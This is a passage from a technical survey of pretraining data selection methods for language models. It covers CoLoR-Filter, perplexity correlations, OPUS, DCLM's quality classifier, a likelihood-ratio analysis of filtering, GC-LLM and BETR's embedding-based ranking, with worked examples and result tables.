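DsDm estimates how training on a document d changes the loss on the target examples B. CoLoR-Filter measures the reverse, how training on B changes the loss on d. The two effects are equal for very small training steps. A step of size η on d lowers the loss on B by about η(g_d · g_B), where g_d and g_B are the gradients of the two losses, and a step on B lowers the loss on d by the same amount. Fine-tuning on B takes many steps, so the equality is only approximate, but measuring the change in a document's loss takes only one forward pass through the model before fine-tuning and one after.

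The score is also closely related to the cross-entropy difference that Moore and Lewis used in 2010. The main change is that the target model starts as a copy of the pool model, so it has already learned the language before it is trained on a small target set. This seems to help. In a related method that Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested, average accuracy was 46.1% when the target model was trained on the benchmark questions alone and 48.5% when it had general pretraining first.

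The main comparison used models with 150 million parameters for both scoring and the final training run. The target set contained 7.4 million tokens of questions with correct answers, taken from the training splits of the eight benchmarks. Each selection method kept one in 16 candidate sequences.

| Training text | Average accuracy on eight benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| Random | 46.3 |
| Random, eight times as much | 47.1 |
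| Lowest loss under the fine-tuned model alone | 46.0 |
| DSIR | 48.3 |
| CoLoR-Filter | 49.1 |

Without the subtraction, selection was slightly worse than random. DSIR achieved most of CoLoR-Filter's 2.8-point gain over random text with a tiny fraction of the compute. CoLoR-Filter's gains were uneven, with ARC-Easy up by 7.4 points and two tasks with binary answers, BoolQ and Winogrande, down by about 4 points each. Brandfonbrener and colleagues consider those two tasks too noisy to interpret at this scale.

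The ARC-Easy result conflicts with the one in the CRISP paper, where cross-entropy difference with neural models gained only half a point. The CRISP experiments targeted one benchmark at a time, so the target model had far fewer examples to train on, which may explain some of the gap.

### Data savings and compute savings

The best-known results come from using the small models to select data for a 1.2-billion-parameter model. With one in 64 candidates kept, the larger model needed 11 times less data to match the benchmark accuracy of a model trained on 25 billion random tokens. When the target was a collection of books, it needed 25 times less data to reach the same loss on unseen books.

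Data savings of this kind leave out the cost of reading the rejected text. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a formula for the total, in units of one forward pass of the small model:

cost = 3m + 2τn + 3nL

Training the original small model on m tokens takes 3m units of compute, where one unit is a forward pass of the small model on one token. Scoring takes 2τn units, because two models read τ candidates for each of the n tokens kept. Training the large model takes 3nL units, where L ≈ 5.5 is the ratio of its forward-pass compute to the small model's. The paper calculates the savings for τ = 16, and the same formula gives the figures for τ = 64.

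| Target | Share kept | Tokens needed to match 25 billion random | Data saving | Compute saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 1 in 16 | 1.5 billion | 17× | 5.0× |
| Books | 1 in 64 | 1.0 billion | 25× | 2.7× |
| Eight benchmarks | 1 in 16 | 3.0 billion | 8× | 2.7× |
| Eight benchmarks | 1 in 64 | 2.3 billion | 11× | 1.2× |

At the setting that gives the elevenfold data saving, scoring uses up almost all of the compute saved in training. A developer who trains several models on the same selection only has to score the data once, and scoring can run in parallel on many machines. Scoring all of C4 takes roughly 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, about a fifth of what DsDm needed.

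Strict selection also leaves little data to train on. The C4 pool had about 175 billion tokens, so keeping one in 64 left fewer than 3 billion. The model trained on them scored 54.6% on the eight benchmarks, while a model trained on 25 billion random tokens scored 53.1%. Keeping one in 16 left enough to train a model for longer, on 10 billion tokens, and it scored 57.6%, the best result in the study. A model trained on 25 billion tokens, with one in seven kept, scored 56.5%.

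Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested whether targeted pretraining still helps when a developer can fine-tune on the benchmark's training questions. After pretraining, they fine-tuned every model on the target set. At 150 million parameters, the model pretrained on CoLoR-Filter data scored 54.3%, compared with 51.8% for one pretrained on an equal amount of random text. At 1.2 billion parameters, they compared the CoLoR-Filter model only with a model pretrained on about ten times as much random text, and it scored slightly lower, at 60.8% compared with 61.6%.

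On six tasks outside the target set, the model trained on a tenth of the data did better on three and worse on three. Two of the three improvements were on two-choice tasks where both models scored close to chance. This suggests that selection did no broad damage, but it is weak evidence of a general gain. CoLoR-Filter also needs a target that differs from the pool. With C4 itself as the target, it did no better than random selection.

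### Perplexity correlations: using models that already exist

DsDm and CoLoR-Filter require a developer to train auxiliary models. Many language models trained on different data are already public, along with their benchmark scores. In *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024) used 90 of them to select data without training any language models for this purpose.

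They measured each model's loss, in bits per byte, on text from tens of thousands of web domains, such as wikipedia.org. If models with a low loss on a domain also tend to do well on the target benchmark, the method treats the domain as good training data. For domain j, the correlation score is

γⱼ = Σ sign(yₖ − yₗ) · (rankⱼ(k) − rankⱼ(l)), summed over all pairs of different models k and l

where yₖ is the benchmark error of model k, and rankⱼ(k) is its position when the models are ordered by loss on the domain, lowest first. Thrush and colleagues use ranks instead of the losses themselves because a few extreme losses would otherwise dominate the sum.

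Suppose three models have benchmark errors of 20%, 40% and 60%. On an astronomy site their losses rank 1, 2 and 3, the same order as their errors. The site's score is the sum, over each pair of models, of the higher-error model's rank minus the lower-error model's rank, which is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. On a shopping site the ranks are 3, 1 and 2, so the score is −2 − 1 + 1 = −2. The method takes domains from the highest score down, using each domain's text once, until it fills the token budget. It then trains a fastText classifier to tell the chosen text from the rest, so it can score individual pages and process pools of any size.

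The models' training data is mostly secret, so the method can't observe the effect of training on a domain. It infers the effect from the correlation between models' losses on that domain and their benchmark performance. A statistical model justifies this by assuming that benchmark error depends on a weighted sum of the domain losses. If none of the weights is negative, sampling domains in proportion to their weights makes the training loss a predictor of benchmark error, so lowering the training loss lowers the error. But the correlation can have other causes. Large models have lower losses on nearly everything and do better on nearly every benchmark, so most domains will show some correlation, and the ranking depends on how much those correlations differ.

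With 160-million-parameter models and eight benchmarks as targets, the method beat DSIR on all eight and roughly matched the best filter from DataComp-LM, a fastText classifier whose training examples researchers had picked by hand. Thrush and colleagues then preregistered further experiments with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and an average over 22 benchmarks. Their method beat the DataComp-LM filter on a lightly filtered pool, with a larger margin for larger models, and the two were close on a pool that had already been heavily filtered. Selection takes little compute beyond running the 90 models on a sample of each domain, since fastText filters the full pool.

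### OPUS: scoring at every training step

The methods so far fix the training set before training starts, but a document that helps a model early in training may teach it nothing later. *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) instead scores documents throughout training. At each step, it reads a small batch of candidates, estimates how much each would lower the loss on a target set, and trains the model on a fraction of them.

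The estimate starts from the dot product of gradients. Earlier methods of this type used the raw gradients, which assumes that training moves the parameters straight along them. Modern training programs use optimizers such as AdamW and Muon, which reshape the gradient before updating the parameters. OPUS therefore applies the optimizer's current transformation first. For a candidate d, with transformed gradient u_d and learning rate η, the score is

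U(d) = η (u_d · g) − η² (u_d · G)

where g is the gradient of the target loss and G is the sum of the transformed gradients of the candidates already chosen for this step. The subtracted term penalises candidates that repeat what the batch already contains. Its exact form requires the curvature of the loss, a matrix too large to compute, so OPUS assumes equal curvature in every direction.

The optimizer matters because it can change which candidate scores higher, as an example with two parameters shows. Suppose the target gradient is (1, 1) and two candidates have gradients (3, 0) and (1, 1.5). Their dot products with the target are 3 and 2.5, so the first scores higher. If the optimizer multiplies the first coordinate by 0.2 because gradients there have been large, the candidates' gradients become (0.6, 0) and (0.2, 1.5). The dot products are then 0.6 and 1.7, so the second scores higher.

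The target set for these calculations is a proxy made of documents from the pool, because Wang and colleagues found that raw benchmark questions differ too much from web text and give unstable gradients. To build the proxy, they embedded the benchmarks' validation questions and the pool's documents, scored each document by its similarity to the nearest question, and kept the highest-scoring 30 million tokens. OPUS thus uses similarity to build its target set, then selects training data by its predicted effect on that target. BETR, covered later, selects the training documents themselves by their similarity to benchmark questions.

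Computing a full gradient for every candidate at every step would be too slow. OPUS instead takes quantities that ordinary training already calculates, compresses them to 8,192 numbers per layer, and reconstructs the dot products from them. It reads only 512 tokens of each candidate, a twelfth of the 6,144-token sequences used for the larger model in the study. The reported overhead is 4.7% of training compute. Building the proxy also requires embeddings of the documents in the pool. Unlike CoLoR-Filter's scores, those from OPUS apply only to one model at one point in training, so each new training run has to compute them again.

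### The reported eightfold saving

Wang and colleagues report that OPUS reduced computation eightfold for GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on the web collection FineWeb, and that training on 30 billion selected tokens beat training on 200 billion. The detailed scores are less impressive. With the Muon optimizer, average accuracy on the ten benchmarks used to build the proxy was 40.29% with random text and 41.75% with OPUS. Across the four combinations of model size and optimizer that they tried on FineWeb, the gain ranged from 0.5 to 2.1 points.

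Compute multipliers in this range are sensitive to small differences in accuracy, because doubling the random text from 30 to 60 billion tokens raised GPT-2 XL's average accuracy by only one point.

Most of the 1.46-point gain also came from a single task, the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to. The score rose from 36.5% to 48.1%, but both models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the task's two options. The table shows the averages with and without this task.

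| Selection method for GPT-2 XL | Ten benchmarks (%) | Without Winograd (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.29 | 40.71 |
| OPUS, always taking the top scorers | 40.49 | 40.92 |
| OPUS, proxy not matched to benchmarks | 41.03 | 41.42 |
| OPUS, benchmark-matched proxy | 41.75 | 41.05 |

Without Winograd, the gain over random text shrinks to a third of a point, and the proxy that ignores the benchmarks does better than the one built from them. The experiment therefore gives little support for the benchmark-matched proxy. Accounting for the optimizer has somewhat better support. GREATS, which uses raw gradients, scored below random selection in three of the four FineWeb settings, although it also differs from OPUS in other ways.

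Other results are more favourable. On FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational, OPUS selected from the lower-rated documents and raised the GPT-2 XL average from 41.8% to 45.0%. About half of that gain remains without Winograd. On six benchmarks not used to build the proxy, the FineWeb models averaged 38.1% with random text and 40.1% with OPUS. When Wang and colleagues continued pretraining Qwen3-8B, a much larger model, on a science collection, half a billion tokens selected by OPUS gave better results than 3 billion tokens without selection.

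### When the proxy leaves something out

A scorer based on a proxy gives higher scores to the kinds of text the proxy contains. If the proxy is mostly English exam questions, training on a page in Tamil may change the parameters in ways that barely affect performance on those questions, so the page will score close to zero at every step.

*Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes this problem in the training of LightningLM, a 120-billion-parameter model built for Indian languages and code, among other things. The project selected data during training using a scorer that relied on a reference proxy. Without intervention, the scorer systematically selected too little Indian-language text and code because the proxy undervalued both. Shravan therefore reserved a fixed share of every batch for data that the scorer would have discarded.

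The evidence that this worked is the model's loss on unseen text from each domain. The report gives no benchmark scores, so we can't tell how much the scorer helped or how much the reserved share hurt performance elsewhere. The report does show the risk of leaving out languages, which an average over ten English benchmarks would not reveal.

### From documents to mixtures: Marin's regression

A reserved share is a sampling weight that a developer sets by judgement. The Marin project instead derived the weights for its 200 groups of documents from the regression described earlier. Held explains that an embedding model assigned the topics without human labels. He adds that the thresholds between quality bands differ for code, prose and mathematics, so that code isn't judged by the standard for prose.

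This approach required too much compute for DsDm. Marin has about five training runs for each of its 200 weights, or roughly a thousand in total, which would be far too few to estimate the 217 million coefficients for C4. The regression needs no gradients or linearised networks, because every data point is the measured result of a training run.

Each run also reflects the combined effect of the groups. DsDm gives a document the same score whatever else is in the training set, but in Marin's experiments a mixture with too much of one topic will score poorly even if the topic is useful in small amounts. Sampling weights can also set how often documents are repeated, which a method that only keeps or discards them can't do. Held considers some documents worth repeating many times and thinks messier ones are still useful, because a deployed model will have to process plenty of messy text.

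The main assumption is that the best mixture for small models is also good for a large one. DsDm and CoLoR-Filter make the same assumption about individual documents. The method takes considerable compute upfront, but once the regression is fitted, predicting the performance of another mixture takes almost none. Marin has published the data from its small runs, so other researchers can fit and test their own regressions.

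## Quality classifiers and the benchmarks behind them

Many developers filter web text without naming a target. They use a quality classifier, a model trained to distinguish a small set of approved texts (the positives) from ordinary web pages (the negatives), and keep the pages with the highest scores. The Apple researchers who developed BETR argue that these filters have benchmark targets anyway, because developers commonly choose among them by benchmark results. How far this is true depends on where the positives come from and how the developers chose them.

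### DCLM-Baseline

To build DCLM-Baseline, Li and colleagues scored the documents of DCLM-RefinedWeb with a fastText classifier and kept the top 10%. FastText learns a vector for every word and short phrase. It represents a document by the average v̄ of these vectors and computes

s = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·v̄ + b))

where training sets the vector a and the number b. The score s lies between 0 and 1, and a high value means that the document looks like the positives. Because v̄ is an average, pasting a second copy of a page below the first leaves the score almost unchanged. In the DSIR example, the same duplication multiplied the weight by 42.

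Li and colleagues trained the classifier on about 200,000 positive examples and as many negative ones, drawing the negatives at random from web text. Half of the positives came from OpenHermes-2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers for training chat assistants. The other half were questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), where people ask for simple explanations, paired with their top-rated answers. As *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out, most of this text is in instruction or question-and-answer form, unlike the encyclopedia articles and books that earlier filters used as positives.

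Li and colleagues chose this combination by testing it against alternatives. For each set of positives, they trained a classifier, kept the top 10% of the pool, and trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens. The first score below is an average over 22 tasks, scaled so that random guessing gives 0. The second is plain accuracy on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

| Positives | 22-task score | MMLU (%) |
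|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Mix resembling GPT-3's (Wikipedia, books, web pages) | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 (pages that Reddit users linked to) | 34.7 | 25.0 |

Benchmark scores thus determined which texts would define quality, but benchmarks have far less influence here than in targeted selection. Picking the best of a dozen filters conveys at most about 3.6 bits of information about the benchmarks (log₂ 12), whereas thousands of target questions specify topics, vocabulary and format in detail.

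Some benchmark material also enters through OpenHermes-2.5 itself. About half of its million examples come from SlimOrca, a set of GPT-4 answers to prompts from FLAN. FLAN is Google's collection of training questions from older benchmarks, including ARC, rewritten as instructions. A random sample of OpenHermes-2.5 will therefore contain reworded benchmark questions, although Li and colleagues didn't select it for that reason.

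Other developers have since reused the classifier, including its choice of positives. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a dataset filtered with DCLM's classifier and a second one trained partly on text that a language model had rated as educational. NVIDIA used the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu filters to sort Nemotron-CC by quality. Li and colleagues' benchmark tests therefore influence the data that developers get when they download either dataset, even if those developers run no benchmark tests themselves.

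### FineWeb2-HQ and MiniCPM4

FineWeb2-HQ is a web dataset in 20 languages, filtered by a classifier whose positive training examples include benchmark questions. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025), which introduced the dataset, describes the method as extending DCLM's approach to other languages. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) list the sources of the positive examples in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*. The two benchmarks are INCLUDE, which collects exam questions in 44 languages, and a translation of MMLU. The other sources are instruction and chat datasets, and the largest, the Aya Collection, dominates the mix.

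If using benchmark questions as positives mainly improved scores on those same benchmarks, gains should be largest on MMLU and INCLUDE. Turki and colleagues' per-benchmark scores for one-billion-parameter models trained on 103 billion tokens allow a rough check. In Chinese, a filter built from these positives raised average accuracy on 13 benchmarks from 40.2% to 41.9%. The three that are versions of MMLU or INCLUDE gained 1.7 points on average, as did the other ten. In Spanish, the three MMLU and INCLUDE versions gained 1.5 points and the other four benchmarks gained 0.9. The direct effect of the benchmark questions therefore looks small, though several of the other Chinese benchmarks also consist of exam questions and could have benefited from the same pages.

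A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Turki and colleagues trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic examples and used it to filter French pages. Neither the translated MMLU nor INCLUDE covers those four languages, so the classifier's training data contained no questions from either benchmark. Its ranking of French pages still correlated at 0.88 with the ranking from a classifier trained on French positives, and the model trained on its selection had a slightly higher average accuracy.

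It is less clear what the two classifiers had in common. Turki and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers may have learned the layout of their positive examples, such as instruction templates, instead of anything deeper about the text. In that case the filter would select text formatted like benchmarks even if its examples included no benchmark questions.

The developers of MiniCPM4, an open Chinese model from 2025, used benchmark results to choose positives, as Li and colleagues had, but their test needed less computing. They trained a nearly finished small model for another 10 billion tokens, with the candidate text making up 30% of the mix, and then compared benchmark scores. This takes about a tenth of the computing time needed to train a small model from scratch, so a team can try many more candidates. Each additional trial also increases the benchmarks' influence on what the filter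 keeps.

### The score as a likelihood ratio

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, work out what a quality classifier's score means. Write p_HQ(x) for the probability of document x among the approved texts, and p_LQ(x) for its probability in the pool. The letters stand for high and low quality. Suppose the training set has n documents of each kind. A document x then appears about n·p_HQ(x) times with the label "approved" and n·p_LQ(x) times with the label "pool". The best possible classifier outputs the share of those appearances that carry the first label:

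s(x) = n·p_HQ(x) / (n·p_HQ(x) + n·p_LQ(x)) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x))

Dividing top and bottom by p_LQ(x) expresses the score through the likelihood ratio r(x) = p_HQ(x) / p_LQ(x):

s(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + 1)

A ratio of 1 gives a score of 0.5, a ratio of 9 gives 0.9, and a ratio of 99 gives 0.99. The score rises with r because its derivative, 1/(r + 1)², is positive, so sorting documents by score gives the same order as sorting by likelihood ratio. Unequal numbers of positives and negatives would change the scores but not the order.

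This is the ratio that Moore and Lewis estimated with two language models and DSIR estimates with hashed word counts. A real classifier also only approximates it. For example, fastText gives two documents with the same average vector the same score, even if their true ratios differ.

### Keeping the top versus resampling

Quality filters and importance resampling thus start from the same ratio, but they use it differently. Resampling draws each document with a chance proportional to r(x). The selected text then has the distribution

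p_LQ(x) · r(x) = p_HQ(x)

so it reproduces the approved set, as far as the pool allows. A quality filter instead keeps every document whose ratio is above a threshold τ and drops the rest. If k is the kept share, the result is

p_top(x) = p_LQ(x) / k = p_HQ(x) / (k · r(x)) where r(x) ≥ τ, and 0 elsewhere

An invented pool with four kinds of page shows the difference.

| Kind of page | Share of pool | Share of approved set | Ratio r | Share after resampling | Share in top 10% |
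|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and listings | 60% | 6% | 0.1 | 6% | 0% |
| Everyday prose | 30% | 30% | 1 | 30% | 0% |
| Explanations | 8% | 40% | 5 | 40% | 80% |
| Exercises with answers | 2% | 24% | 12 | 24% | 20% |

Resampling reproduces the proportions of the approved set. Everyday prose makes up 30% of the approved set, but the filter removes all of it because it is just as common in the pool. Exercises have the highest ratio but end up slightly rarer than in the approved set, because the filter keeps the surviving pages in the proportions they had in the pool. Explanations only just pass the threshold, but their share doubles.

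A model trained on the top 10% would therefore be poor at predicting the approved set as a whole. Nait Saada and colleagues show this by splitting the expected loss on the approved set into two parts:

loss = H(p_HQ) + KL(p_HQ ‖ p_top)

H is the entropy of the approved text, which filtering doesn't change, and KL is the divergence between the approved and selected texts. The formula assumes a model that reproduces its training distribution perfectly. Dropping spam reduces the divergence, but dropping everyday prose increases it, because the model then has to predict a third of the approved text without having been trained on anything like it. As k shrinks, the loss should therefore fall at first and then rise.

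### Five sets of positives compared

To test this, Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on text from RedPajama-v2. Their classifier was a logistic regression on embeddings of 384 numbers. They tried five sets of positives:

- OpenOrca, 3 million GPT answers to FLAN prompts, from which SlimOrca was later drawn
- KnowledgePile, 1 million web documents on specialist subjects
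- openwebmath, 6.3 million web pages about mathematics
- OpenHermes and ELI5 together, as in DCLM
- about 2,250 ARC-Easy questions

For each set, they varied k, the share of text kept, always keeping enough to train without repetition. They then measured the model's accuracy on ARC-Easy and its loss on the positive examples.

Selecting with ARC-Easy questions gave the best ARC-Easy accuracy, even though they were by far the smallest set. Accuracy generally rose with stricter selection, except with openwebmath, where it dipped at the strictest settings, probably because the selected pages had become too specialised.

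The loss on the positives, by contrast, kept falling as selection tightened only when ARC-Easy was the positive set. With each of the other four sets, it fell at first and then rose. For OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, strict selection produced models that predicted the positives worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool. Yet those models did better on ARC-Easy, so a closer fit to the positives can't explain their improvement.

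Nait Saada and colleagues attribute this to the classifier filtering the approved set as well as the pool. Approved documents that resemble ordinary web text, like the everyday prose in the example, have low ratios, so the filter discards pages similar to them. To check this, they divided KnowledgePile into ten equal groups by classifier score. As k shrank, the loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring group and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring group. Averaging over the ten groups gives the U-shaped curve.

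The high-scoring groups also had average embeddings closer to that of ARC-Easy. Fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved its ARC-Easy accuracy, while fine-tuning on the same number of tokens from the full set did not. A developer who picks KnowledgePile for its general quality may therefore end up selecting for the part of it that resembles school science.

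ARC-Easy may be the exception because its questions all have the same form and differ from nearly everything in a web crawl, so the classifier has no large group of ordinary-looking positives to neglect. Nait Saada and colleagues didn't test other benchmarks as positives in this comparison, so it's uncertain whether the loss would also fall steadily for a broad one such as MMLU.

Comparing the classifier with CRISP, the clustering method described earlier, tests the explanation further. CRISP tries to match the distribution of the positives, and it achieved a lower loss on them. When the positives were ARC-Easy questions, CRISP also had higher accuracy on ARC-Easy, consistent with Grangier and colleagues, who found it three points ahead of a classifier. When the positives were OpenOrca, the classifier had higher accuracy. So matching the target set closely helps when that set is the benchmark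 itself, but when it is a broad collection that someone hopes is good, discarding its more ordinary parts works better.

This second result conflicts with the DSIR experiments, where resampling towards Wikipedia and books beat keeping the highest-weighted examples by 0.9 points on GLUE. Those experiments tested BERT models on language understanding, whereas Nait Saada and colleagues relied mostly on ARC-Easy's science questions because small models score above chance on them. A filter that favours explanatory text could easily do well on science questions and poorly on GLUE.

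### Does the classifier measure quality?

Another experiment in the same paper seems to show that filtered web text can be better than approved text. Nait Saada and colleagues used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the pool as a new approved set, large enough to train on directly. They then trained a second classifier with this set as its positives and kept the top 1%. The model trained on the 1% scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for the model trained on the new approved set.

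They conclude that developers may gain more from filtering than from collecting or generating more high-quality text. The experiment supports this only weakly. Its "approved" text was a fifth of a web crawl, so the result shows that strict filtering beat loose filtering, not that filtered web pages would beat an equally large collection of carefully written text.

Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a test of whether a score measures quality. They call one dataset better conditioned than another if a model trained on the first gets a lower loss on the second than a model trained on the second itself. This can happen in a finite training run because cleaner data may be easier to learn from. It couldn't happen with unlimited training, since the best training data for a type of text would then be that same type of text.

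Nait Saada and colleagues first tried the test on artificial data, made by shuffling the words of some documents. Models trained on less-shuffled data mostly had a lower loss on more-shuffled data than models trained on the more-shuffled data itself. This roughly held for models from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Datasets built from high and low classifier scores showed no such ordering. They infer that the score reflects style and subject more than quality, and describe the filter as only "a way to better align with downstream evaluations".

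This is close to the BETR researchers' claim, but the test is demanding. A clear article about photosynthesis would do little to help a model predict shop listings or song lyrics, yet few people would call it low-quality for that reason. If high-scoring text fails the test, it doesn't make everything else easier to learn, but it could still teach abilities that no benchmark in the study measures.

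They advise using filters to remove bad text at scale rather than to find a tiny "golden" subset. This advice is in some tension with their own curves, in which ARC-Easy accuracy mostly kept rising as the share of data kept shrank, and the best share to keep is disputed. Strict filters may also favour pages that contain test questions. Common Crawl highlights a 2026 paper on the Gaperon models as evidence that neural quality filters amplify this contamination.

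### A written specification instead of examples

A developer can describe useful text in words instead of supplying positive examples. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) presents such a system, called GC-LLM. A language model receives a page's raw HTML and a written specification of useful training data, then either turns the page into clean text or discards it. It could, for instance, remove the menus from the lichen page and keep the explanation, whether or not the page resembled a Reddit answer.

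From the same Common Crawl pages, GC-LLM produced 13.5 times as many training tokens as the DCLM pipeline and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC. Strict filters such as DCLM's can leave too little text for long training runs, so the larger yield matters there. Repeating data can make up for some of the shortage. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) reports that ten passes over DCLM-Baseline can beat one pass over the ten-times-larger pool it came from.

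The extra text did not hurt performance. Liang trained models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters and measured their loss on two evaluation suites. The models trained on GC-LLM's output had losses up to 12.9% lower, in bits per byte, than those trained on DCLM or Nemotron-CC data. A 12.9% reduction would lower a loss of 0.80 bits per byte to about 0.70.

Running a large language model on billions of pages is expensive, so Liang trained three small models to imitate it: a fastText classifier, a transformer with 26 million parameters and a BERT model with 68 million. Their combined decisions to keep or discard a page matched the original model's 94.6% of the time. For the two larger model sizes, training on the data they selected lowered the best bits-per-byte result by a further 5.3% to 9.1%. Liang used them to build Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens. The production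 system is therefore a set of classifiers again, but trained on decisions based on a specification instead of on a collection of approved texts.

These gains may not come from better selection alone, because GC-LLM also replaces the program that extracts text from HTML. Li and colleagues found that switching extractors alone changed the 22-task score by almost four points. The 13.5-fold increase in tokens also seems to have several causes. DCLM's classifier keeps a tenth of the documents it scores, so removing it would increase the yield roughly tenfold. The rest of the increase probably comes from changes to extraction and the earlier filtering rules.

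A specification also doesn't guarantee independence from benchmarks, because a developer can rewrite it after each round of evaluation, just as Li and colleagues compared sets of positives. But anyone can read the criteria in a specification, whereas those of a fastText classifier are spread over millions of word vectors. GC-LLM's baselines were both general-purpose datasets, so its results don't show whether a written specification can match a filter aimed directly at the evaluation tasks.

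## Ranking by embedding similarity: how BETR works

BETR, short for benchmark-targeted ranking, is a filter that directly targets the evaluation tasks. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues at Apple introduced it in July 2025 in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. Like DCLM-Baseline, it uses a fastText classifier to score every document in the pool. But it takes its positive training examples from the pool itself instead of outside collections, choosing web documents whose embeddings are close to those of benchmark questions.

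### A ranked list for every question

BETR starts with a sample of 10 million documents, less than 0.1% of the pool. The target set contains more than 14,000 examples from ten benchmarks, with the same number from each so that the largest benchmarks don't dominate. Mizrahi and colleagues take the examples from training splits, except for LAMBADA, which has only a test set, so they use a third of that set as targets and test on the rest.

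BETR turns each benchmark example into a text by joining the question, the correct answer and any supporting material. The text for the lichen question from ARC-Easy would end with the word "food". Questions from SciQ, another science benchmark, also come with a passage that explains the answer.

An embedding model then converts each example and each sampled document into a vector. For the main experiments, the team used Arctic-Embed L 2.0, a model designed for document search. The similarity between an example with vector b and a document with vector d is the cosine of the angle between them:

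cos(b, d) = (b · d) / (|b| |d|)

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

For each question, BETR sorts the 10 million documents from most to least similar. The position of document j in the list for question i is its rank rᵢⱼ, with 1 for the closest document. Each document now has more than 14,000 ranks, which BETR has to combine into one score. It first applies a function v(r) that gives better ranks higher values. It can then take the mean over all M questions,

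Sⱼ = (1/M) Σᵢ v(rᵢⱼ)

or the maximum,

Sⱼ = maxᵢ v(rᵢⱼ)

The mean favours documents that are fairly close to many questions, while the maximum favours documents that are very close to at least one.

### A worked example

Suppose there are five documents and only two questions, one about lichens and one about evaporation. The list for the lichen question is A, B, C, D, E, and the list for the evaporation question is C, B, D, E, A. The table uses v(r) = log₂(1/r), which is 0 for first place, −1 for second and −2 for fourth.

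| Document | Lichen rank | Evaporation rank | Mean value | Maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a page about lichens | 1 | 5 | −1.16 | 0 |
| B: an overview of school science | 2 | 2 | −1.00 | −1 |
| C: a page about evaporation | 3 | 1 | −0.79 | 0 |
| D: kettle reviews | 4 | 3 | −1.79 | −1.58 |
| E: a weather forecast | 5 | 4 | −2.16 | −2 |

The mean ranks B above A because B is near the top of both lists. The maximum reverses the order, because A is the closest document to the lichen question and its last place in the other list doesn't matter.

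Under the mean, the choice of v can change the order of the documents. With v(r) = 1/r, document A scores (1 + 1/5)/2 = 0.6 and B scores 0.5, so A moves ahead. This function falls steeply after first place, so one very good rank can outweigh several mediocre ones, and the mean behaves more like the maximum. Under the maximum, the choice of v doesn't affect the order, because any function that decreases with rank sorts the documents by their best rank.

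BETR's main version uses the maximum. A document's score therefore depends only on its best position in any of the 14,000 lists.

### What the ranks do

A simpler method would skip the ranks and score each document by its highest cosine similarity to any benchmark question. Wang and colleagues did this with the same embedding model to build the proxy set for OPUS. But some questions may have thousands of fairly similar web pages while others have almost none, and a single cosine cut-off would then select mostly pages for the well-covered questions. With ranks, every question contributes the same number of documents down to any given rank. Mizrahi and colleagues don't report a comparison of the two methods, so it's unclear how much this matters.

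The top tenth of the 10-million-document sample contains a million documents. If the lists for 14,000 questions had no documents in common, the closest 71 from each would fill it. Because the lists overlap, the actual cut-off is at about rank 200, or the top 0.002% of a list. A document therefore enters the top tenth if it is among the 200 or so closest to at least one question. The 14,000 top-200 lists have about 2.8 million places in total, so a selected document appears in nearly three of them on average.

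Overlap probably also explains why the benchmarks contribute unequally. Mizrahi and colleagues credited each selected document to the benchmark with the question that ranked it highest. On DCLM-RefinedWeb, TriviaQA accounted for 15.1% of the selection, while ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and SciQ accounted for about 6% each. All three are science benchmarks, so their questions have many nearest pages in common, and the credit for those pages is split among them. The only other benchmark below 11% was LAMBADA, with 6.6%. Its examples are passages from books, and many of them may have the same nearest pages of fiction.

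Even the top-ranked documents are only moderately similar to the questions, with a cosine of about 0.5 to the question for which they ranked highest. Part of the reason may be that a question covers one fact, whereas a web page usually covers many. Mizrahi and colleagues take the low figure to show how little benchmark examples and web text overlap. It also suggests that the selected documents are not mainly copies of the questions, since copies should have cosines close to 1.

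A good rank therefore means only that other documents are even less similar. For some questions, the 200 closest pages may contain nothing that helps with the answer. The paper has charts of the selected text's topics and formats but no sample documents, so readers can't inspect individual choices as they can with DsDm's leather sofa advertisement.

### From the sample to the whole pool

Embedding the whole pool would take too much compute. An encoder with 300 million parameters uses about two operations per parameter for each token, so processing the 24 trillion tokens of DCLM-RefinedWeb would take about 1.4 × 10²² FLOPs, two and a half times the compute of the common training run described earlier. Embedding a sample of less than 0.1% of the pool reduces this to around 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Comparing the vectors adds little, because each comparison takes only a few thousand operations.

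Mizrahi and colleagues train a fastText classifier to predict which documents belong to the top tenth of a ten-million-document sample. The positives are the million documents with the best scores, and the negatives are an equal number drawn from the other nine million. The classifier's features are single words and pairs of adjacent words. It scores every document in the pool, and BETR keeps the highest-scoring documents until they make up 10% of the tokens. The team sets the threshold by scoring a separate set of 100,000 documents.

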